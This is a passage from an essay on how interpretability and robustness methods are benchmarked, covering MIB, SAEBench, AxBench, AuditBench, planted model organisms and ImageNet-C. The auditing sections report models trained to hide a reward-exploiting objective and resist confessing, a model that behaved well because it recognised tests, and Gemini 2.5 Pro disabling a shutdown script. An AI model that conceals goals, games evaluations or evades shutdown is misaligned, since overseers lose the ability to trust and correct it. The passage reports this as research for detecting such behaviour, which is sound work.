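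No entry had a score on the model with the known circuit, the only one where the organizers could compare a circuit with the right answer. The contest was also not fully independent, since two of the organizers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, coauthored one of the entries. Automatic scoring on private data limits the harm this could do, but the Bureau of Standards had no such ties to the speech laboratories it tested.

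The only team in the causal variable track extended DAS by letting it transform the model's activations nonlinearly as well as rotate them. On a task about the country, continent and language of cities, this method scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS in Llama. On the carried-digit task, it did no better than DAS.

A more flexible featurizer may compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached over 80 percent on the same kind of swap in untrained models with random weights. They conclude that the test is vacuous unless researchers limit the featurizer's complexity in advance. Arad and colleagues accept the problem and ask for more controls. The winning entry's score can't rule out that its featurizer computed the variables itself, though the result from untrained models doesn't prove that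 it did.

### The same circuit can score 87 percent or over 100

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the experimenter removes the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested a well-known circuit for the names task in GPT-2, which its discoverers had reported recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. The discoverers had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole components. Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead, which fits the description better, and the median score was well over 100 percent. Other reasonable changes to the procedure lowered the score.

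The score even depends on whether the experimenter averages the preferences before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2, the two averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average to 137.5. On some real sentences the percentage ran into the tens of thousands. The circuit matched the model reasonably well on average, but often didn't match it on individual sentences.

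There is often no single correct way to remove components, because different procedures test different claims. If the experimenter sets the removed components' activity to zero, the model may lose the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the parts that compute it. If the experimenter instead uses average activity from similar sentences, that information remains, and the circuit only has to choose the name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the removal method partly defines the task.

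MIB fixes the counterfactual input for every example, which makes different teams' scores comparable, just as word error rates became comparable when every laboratory used the same scoring program. But another procedure might still rank the circuits differently, and there is no special reason to think MIB's is the right one.

A circuit can also be perfectly faithful without anybody understanding it. The whole network, for example, always has a faithfulness of exactly 1. MIB discourages this by testing circuits of many sizes, but in a large model even one percent of the connections may be far more than a person can follow. Teams upload what is essentially a file of numbers. They don't have to state what any component does, and nobody has to read the file and try to use it. MIB therefore measures how well a method locates the parts responsible for a behavior, which is only the first step in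 explaining it.

### Do better autoencoder scores bring practical gains?

Researchers had been improving sparse autoencoders for years with a proxy of their own. They train an autoencoder to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and h is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Most papers that proposed a new design reported results on the same two criteria, giving its reconstruction accuracy for a given number of active features.

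*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains why scoring an autoencoder on how accurately it reconstructs activity from few active features can mislead. An autoencoder with unlimited features could give every pattern of activity its own feature. It would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it. Real autoencoders have milder versions of this fault. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may fail, seemingly at random, on five percent of them because more specific features represent those words instead.

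SAEBench trained over 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, including the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Another metric, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as a person's profession and gender. The experimenter switches off the few features most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. In targeted probe perturbation, switching off the features for one category should make the classifier for that category less accurate without affecting the others.

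Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, scored best on five of the eight metrics within the usual range of sparsity, although two other designs reconstructed the model's activity more accurately. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual proxies, such as reconstruction accuracy, do not reliably improve practical performance.

That conclusion is right about the old proxy, but it overstates how practical most of the new metrics are, since few people need to remove gender from a classifier in this way. Perhaps the most practical is unlearning, in which researchers try to remove dangerous knowledge of biology from a model without harming its other abilities. However, the main model in the study had enough of this knowledge for a meaningful test on only one of the available question sets. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler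 methods beat sparse autoencoders on several tasks. SAEBench gives good evidence that one proxy fails to predict others, but much less evidence about which autoencoder would help somebody do a job.

SAEBench argues against merging its metrics into one score, because users want different things and any weighting would be arbitrary. This is sensible advice for users, but it means the benchmark lacks the single agreed score of a common task. A researcher whose design does badly on most of the metrics can still advertise the one where it wins.

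### An audit of SAEBench

David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, later audited it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends dropping spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka autoencoders had come first.

He first scored a single autoencoder five times, changing only the random numbers used in the scoring. Some metrics hardly changed. But on targeted probe perturbation with 50 features switched off, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. He then scored autoencoders at different points in their training. With 500 features switched off, both suspect metrics fell during training, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse.

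The audit also included a test that resembles ordinary hill climbing. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of the Matryoshka design, three times each with different random starting values. Counting each setting of a metric separately, he had 34 scores. For nine of them, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training. Only seven distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. A researcher who trained each version once and kept the best scorer would mostly be choosing at random.

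ImageNet's rankings, by contrast, held even when the photographs were changed. Part of the difference may be the amount of test data. The most reliable metric Chanin tested, which checks whether a few features are enough to recognize a concept, uses 113 datasets. An older, noisier version uses five. The metrics' rankings were also moderately correlated for very different designs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but barely correlated for similar ones, at 0.08. SAEBench can therefore help researchers choose between very different designs, but it is a poor guide to the many small improvements that made common tasks so productive elsewhere.

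### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A simple way to test an interpretability score is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for saliency maps in 2018, comparing the maps a method produces for a trained network with those it produces for a network with random weights. If the maps are similar, they can't be explaining what the trained network learned.

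Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same with sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the parameters with random numbers in several ways, and trained autoencoders on both the random and the normal models.

Their main metric was automated interpretability. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then gets new passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge which markings are correct. If its judgments are accurate, the description fits the feature.

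In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and on the largest model the results overlapped. The metric does measure something, since scores fell almost to chance in a control where the same word produced different random activity each time it appeared. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models, and an earlier study had found a clear difference in models with a single layer.

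The likely explanation is that some features are easy to describe without being interesting. A random network still responds to the same word in the same way, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few words. The standard score did not reflect this difference.

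Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the check around by keeping the language model intact and making part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the model's activity. In one version they froze the encoder at its random starting values, and in another the decoder. In a third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to stay close to its random start. They report these scores:

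| Metric | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognizing concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If these metrics measured how much an autoencoder had learned about the model, the fully trained ones should have won easily. A defender could object that the other versions were only partly random. "Close" in the third version meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. That is a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. The frozen versions also trained the parts that were not frozen. The experiment therefore shows that high scores on these metrics are weak evidence that sparse autoencoders have found the model's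 own concepts, though it doesn't show that they learn nothing.

A further experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, using artificial data whose true features they knew, supports the same conclusion. Three of the four designs captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones.

### How the benchmarks meet the five conditions

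MIB and SAEBench can now be held to the same five conditions as speech recognition, translation and ImageNet:

| Condition | MIB | SAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answer | Partly, since the model's behavior is a fact, but the result depends on how the experimenter intervenes | Only for concepts that people have labeled, not for the model's own features |
| Cheap, repeatable scoring | Yes, automatic and with fixed counterfactual inputs | Cheap, at one to two hours per autoencoder, but several metrics are noisy |
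| Slower trusted check | Only on one small model with a known circuit | No |
| Informative after optimization | Unknown, with so few entries, though flexible featurizers are a warning | Doubtful, since most metrics can't rank similar designs |
| Trivial methods fail | Random circuits do, but swapping all the activity can score 100% in one layer | No, partly random autoencoders come close to trained ones |

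MIB is clearly better than SAEBench, and its weaknesses look easier to fix. For example, its organizers could require every entry to include the model with the known circuit, and could add random networks to the causal variable track. SAEBench needs better metrics before a contest would be worth holding. Both benchmarks most need a slower check like the one human judges provided in translation. One candidate is an exercise in which teams search a model for a planted flaw.

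Explanations could also be judged by the standards of ordinary science. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation program trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active whenever the program chooses a masculine word might simply represent "male", or it might represent "doctor", which would suggest a bias. Both explanations fit the training text perfectly, so a score on similar text can't tell them apart. That requires testing the program on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man.

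Lee and colleagues cite a real case of this problem. In conversations, researchers found an autoencoder feature that seemed to represent a model's refusal to answer harmful requests, but the feature no longer worked when they gave the model ordinary web text.

A referee could build a contest on this idea. Each team would submit a written explanation of some behavior, and the referee would choose new inputs on which rival explanations disagree. People who had read one of the explanations, but could not run the model, would predict what the model does on those inputs. The referee would score their predictions against the model's actual behavior, which provides an independent answer. An explanation that nobody could follow would score badly. The contest would be slow and expensive, as human judging is in translation, so it would suit a yearly check better than daily work.

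## Interpretability: scoring methods on tasks with a known answer

Researchers can also test interpretability methods without deciding what it means to understand a network. In a *known-answer test*, the experimenters plant a fact in a model, or choose one they can check, and see whether a method helps somebody find or change it. This gives the referee an independent answer to score against, which MIB and SAEBench mostly lack. It also makes the choice of task matter more, because a method can do well for reasons that have little to do with the network's internals.

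### Planted flaws in image classifiers

A *trojan* is a flaw that someone deliberately trains into a network. The network behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and then gives a wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper et al. (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover them.

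The researchers first tried 16 tools that produce saliency maps. They gave the tools a large advantage by using pictures that already contained the trigger, but the tools still often failed. This is strong evidence against the tools, since they are meant to highlight the cause of an answer. Someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have such pictures, so the researchers also tested seven feature synthesis methods, which construct revealing inputs from scratch.

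*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest in which entrants had to help crowdworkers identify trojans in ImageNet-scale networks. The entries set a new record on the 2023 benchmark, but the organizers concluded that helping people find trojans reliably was still hard.

The method in *TextCAVs* (2024), which lists in words the concepts that most affect a network's answer, came third, but its users identified all four of the contest's secret trojans. Those four may have been easier to identify. A contest of this kind also scores the tool and its user together, and an expert working interactively may get more out of a tool than a crowdworker does.

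### AxBench: detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two tasks that sparse autoencoders should be good at. In concept detection, a method uses a model's internal activity to classify whether a passage contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it changes that activity so that the model's answers include the concept. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts at each layer. Another language model wrote most of the examples, including difficult ones that used a related word in a different sense, such as a passage about the card game bridge.

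The detection score is the probability that a method rates a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. For steering, a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept (c), follows the user's instruction (i) and reads as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1i+\frac1f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets nothing. These were the average results for some of the methods:

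| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a simple trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
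| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means takes the average activity on passages that contain the concept and subtracts the average on passages that don't. It beat sparse autoencoders on both tasks.

The detection result reveals less about autoencoders than it seems to. When Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the feature, instead of relying on its automatic description, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the problem was therefore in the descriptions, which they acknowledge tend to be about particular words and miss abstract ideas. Counting words also scored 0.914 without any access to the model, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method gives insight into a network.

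The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering, so a direction that reveals whether a concept is present may work poorly for changing what the model does.

Prompting easily won AxBench's steering test, partly because the test uses tasks that prompting can handle, such as getting a model to mention a bridge. Steering would be more valuable where prompting doesn't work, and AxBench doesn't cover such cases.

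In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labeled autoencoder features with a supervised procedure. Steering then came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark, though LoRA had scored well below prompting. This is how a common task should work, with critics able to dispute a result by improving the losing method and running the test again. But sparse autoencoders were attractive mainly because they would find concepts without supervision, and the improved version gives up some of that advantage.

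### Autoencoder features as classifiers

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether autoencoders add anything to the tools practitioners already have. They collected 113 tasks in which a classifier had to use a language model's internal activity to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They expected autoencoder features to help most under difficult conditions, because a classifier that starts from meaningful concepts should need less data. So they tried small training sets, unbalanced categories, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training examples.

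The researchers' main procedure follows what a sensible practitioner would do. They try five standard types of classifier on validation data, keep the best, and score it on separate test data. Then they repeat the process with autoencoder classifiers among the options. This avoids the mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the test. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding autoencoders brought no meaningful gain with small training sets or unbalanced categories either. For the other two conditions, they compared an autoencoder directly with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, and again found no advantage.

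A feature that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, which showed that the feature responded to the English phrase rather than to the idea of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder classifiers that combined information from every word in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which autoencoder classifiers outperformed ordinary ones rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. They then gave the ordinary classifiers a better way to combine information from all the words, and the share fell to 8.7 percent.

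Even so, these results can't settle whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of those concepts might improve classification only a little, because ordinary classifiers already do well. The features were also useful in a way the scores don't measure. One of them led the researchers to suspect that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. Logistic regression could identify the same errors, but they tried it only after the feature had made them suspect the labels.

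### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games come closer to what many people want from interpretability, which is to discover that a model has an aim its developers don't know about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting the automatic scoring used in its training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

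The successful teams had several tools, including sparse autoencoders, whose active features gave clues to the objective. But Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points out that they also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The game showed that people can uncover a concealed objective with enough help, but it is weak evidence that doing so requires looking inside the model. Four teams are also too few to compare tools, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

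AuditBench makes the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests, in a large language model. They made four models for each behavior, 56 in all, by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, and by using either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

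The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behavior. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The three best tools never looked inside the model:

| Tool | Used directly | With a second model writing varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
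| Having the model continue plain text outside the chat format | about 35% | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer for it | about 35% | 51.6% |

The same techniques didn't help when the agent used them directly, so the gain came from the second model's work. AuditBench therefore partly compares how much engineering has gone into each tool. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity also needed several rounds of filtering before the agent could use them, and more filtering might improve them.

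The ranking of the tools also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the easiest type, tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but on models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

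Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that was subtly biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which pointed it toward the subject of regulation. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with either of two prompting tools. This model was also one of the twelve the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it wasn't a held-out test.

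A method can also score poorly because the investigator uses it badly. In one test, the model cheated at programming by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features about the input and output of programming problems, but the agent didn't follow up on them and instead asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A better investigator might reverse some of the rankings.

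### Are planted facts too easy to find?

Every auditing result depends on the assumption that finding a planted behavior resembles finding one that arose in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption by planting the same behavior in different ways. Each of their *model organisms*, the term for models deliberately altered like this, had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

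The researchers used seven training procedures and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a method might have done better on one model because its quirk was stronger. They then tried to identify the quirks with several interpretability methods, including *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

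Success varied widely with the training procedure, and the procedures ranked differently for different quirks. The most realistic procedure worked the quirk into data from the model's original training and usually made it among the hardest to find. On average, quirks were also harder to find in models trained to imitate another quirky model's answers than in models trained directly. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in the imitating models and 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained ones. One possible reason is that the usual training texts are written in an unnatural style that leaves a trace in the model's activity, while imitating models are trained only on their teacher's ordinary answers.

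These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. But the experiment shows that a tool's score on one kind of planted quirk depends partly on how the experimenters planted it. The methods also generally did best when they could compare the altered model with the original, and an auditor of a real system may not have a clean original.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers check both whether a planted behavior appears and whether the altered model remains about as capable as the original. If it is much less capable, researchers can learn little from it about normal models. Earlier studies reported how often the behavior appeared, but seldom whether the model kept its general abilities or whether its internal activity still looked natural.

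Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided planting altogether. Their test is close to a contest in which people use explanations to predict a model's behavior on new inputs, but AI agents make the predictions. It works in four steps:

1. A language model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator agent looks for unexpected behavior in the answers.
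3. The agent edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A second agent, which hasn't seen those measurements, predicts whether a given edit changes the behavior.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than the first value and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused the error. An edit counts as changing the behavior if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and this one moved it by 83.

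Karvonen and colleagues gave the predicting agent one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's activity in sentences. With each tool, the agent predicted no better than it did from the conversation alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predicting agents from three companies. The researchers had helped invent two of the three tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

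Their explanation is that planted quirks stand out. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, the word may be active inside it although nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the Gemma example, nothing was out of place because the misleading names were in the prompt. The agent needed to find out that those names had caused the mistake. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behavior, the connection was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output in only 0.6 percent of cases.

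This is the best evidence so far that success with planted quirks may not carry over. It applies only to tools that read a model's activity, because the researchers excluded methods that alter it. Using those methods would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. The researchers also don't know how well any tool could have done, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

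Another problem may remain even with better tasks. Researchers can score a tool only where they have another way to learn the answer, and in those cases they don't need the tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that the test is still worth having. If a tool fails on questions people can check, they should trust it less on questions they can't, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested.

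### DeepMind's proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already decided to rely on checkable tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested. It then looks for a proxy task on today's models and asks whether success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

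The team made this decision partly out of regret. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. It improved those scores without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. The team learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part they didn't. Nanda was also the senior author of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so this evidence partly overlaps with that study's.

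The Google DeepMind team's favorite example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to zero, apparently because the model recognized the tests and behaved well. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The group derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Prompting could not easily have achieved this, since a model that is good at spotting tests may also spot an attempt to convince it that it isn't being tested. Google DeepMind considers it possible but unlikely that the subtraction itself made the model behave worse.

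In another case, the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown instruction did, it always complied. This is a success if the aim is to learn whether a model is dangerous, whatever method is used, but as a test of interpretability tools it mainly shows that the problem was too easy to need them.

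Unlike a common task, DeepMind's approach has no shared score or referee, and each project chooses its own proxy task and may change it along the way. The team warns that a proxy task is "not some benchmark to blindly optimise". This flexibility protects researchers from tuning a method to the quirks of one test, but it also makes results from different groups hard to compare and lets researchers choose tasks that suit their methods. AuditBench provides a shared benchmark for one kind of task, but it has the weaknesses that come from planting the answers.

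### The case for following curiosity

Some researchers think a task chosen in advance would have prevented their best work. Lindsey's group usually starts with a question, tries whatever seems interesting, and looks for an objective test at the end. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when the group wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. If the researchers had scored directions by how much misbehavior they produced, they might have chosen one that simply made the model behave badly, and learned nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

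Lindsey supervised another project that spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character, and they could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind recommends stopping an exploration after about two weeks if it hasn't led to something testable, although it would allow an extension. A strict two-week limit might have ended this project too early.

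Others defend more ambitious aims. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that fully understanding a network would make it much easier to work out what is going on, and that the field has made progress toward simpler and more faithful circuits. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered DeepMind at a workshop with the history of glassmaking in Venice, whose 17th-century upheaval reminded him of the field today. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. Like the argument that benchmarks discard ideas whose value appears late, this one relies on famous successes and gives no way to tell how many other curious researchers found nothing.

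DeepMind concedes much of this. Its team disagrees internally about how much undirected research the field needs, and wants some of it to continue. The team argues only that undirected research already attracts more people than its results justify, because they enjoy it, and admits that this is hard to measure. It also attributes part of Lindsey's success to unusually good judgment and early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. Researchers without those advantages need a test more, to help them decide when to stop.

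Exploratory tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody would otherwise think of, which DeepMind considers the main strength of sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts translated into English with the answers left in the original language. Given only a description of the behavior, Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. A fairer test would collect guesses from people and language models before anyone looked inside the model, then count how often the tool found a correct explanation that none of them had proposed.

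## Robustness to changed conditions

Robustness to changed conditions is closer to the original common task than interpretability is, because people usually know the right answers. The hard part is choosing which changes to test. A program may have to process a child's drawing, or photos taken in fog, with a new camera or in an unfamiliar country, and a benchmark can include only some of these. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible change an ill-posed problem, because it lacks a formal description. Researchers have instead built benchmarks for particular changes, hoping that gains on these will carry over to others.

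### ImageNet-C

For years, the standard benchmark of this kind was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to corrupt ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light such as snow and fog, and four digital faults such as heavy compression. Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test. They fixed the list to stop researchers from reporting only the corruptions that suited their method.

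Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet. For corruption c, the corruption error of a model f is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where E is the share of photographs the model gets wrong at severity s. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better.

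A model can improve its mCE by becoming more accurate in general. Suppose a new model gets 24 percent of clear photographs wrong and an average of 50 percent of foggy ones, while AlexNet gets 44 and 70 percent wrong. The new model's corruption error is 50/70, or 71 percent, which looks like a big gain in robustness even though fog raises both models' error by 26 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore proposed a second measure, the relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clear photographs before taking the ratio. In this example it would be 100 percent, meaning no gain in robustness.

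The actual results were similar. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network than AlexNet, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 percent, but the relative measure showed almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet designs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions, because earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for other kinds. They still expected that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", since the corruptions were so varied. That was optimistic, because noise and blur make up 7 of the 15 corruptions and so nearly half of the score. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) also points out that ImageNet-C has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. Partly hidden objects probably matter more than frosted-glass blur for a camera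 in a crowded shop.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this hope in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Many conditions were artificial, including ImageNet-C's corruptions. Others used unaltered images from new sources, such as the rebuilt ImageNet test set, photos of household objects in unusual scenes, and video frames.

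They first needed a way to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80 percent on the standard test to 75 on the changed one, and another falls from 90 to 76. The second has the higher score on the changed test, but it has also lost far more. *Effective robustness* is a model's accuracy on the changed data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

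Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed one, and β is the accuracy on the changed test that ordinary models with the same acc₁ typically reach. If ordinary models follow the straight line that Recht and colleagues found for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the example works out like this:

| | Standard test | Changed test | Expected on changed test | Effective robustness |
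|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 75 | 69 | +6 |
| Second model | 90 | 76 | 80 | −4 |

A method can increase effective robustness while lowering accuracy on the changed data. Networks trained to resist adversarial images gained an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames. But those built on ResNet-50 were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the same frames than a ResNet-50 without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore ask that a method also have *relative robustness*, meaning that it raises accuracy on the changed data.

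Most methods for making models robust gave little or no effective robustness to natural changes. Among models that used such methods or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs in the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in robustness to the new photographs.

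Larger and more varied training data helped, but not much. Of the best models, one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, while another trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing. Training on random fractions of ImageNet didn't change effective robustness, so the number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, and variety or better labels may matter more.

These results show that the average over many corruptions was a poor proxy for natural robustness, but they don't show that artificial changes are useless. Taori and colleagues found that a few single corruptions, such as changes of brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average did. One method of training on artificially distorted pictures added 11.2 points of effective robustness on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories. Taori and colleagues also warn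 that their natural datasets cover only a few of the changes a model could encounter.

### When ordinary accuracy is enough

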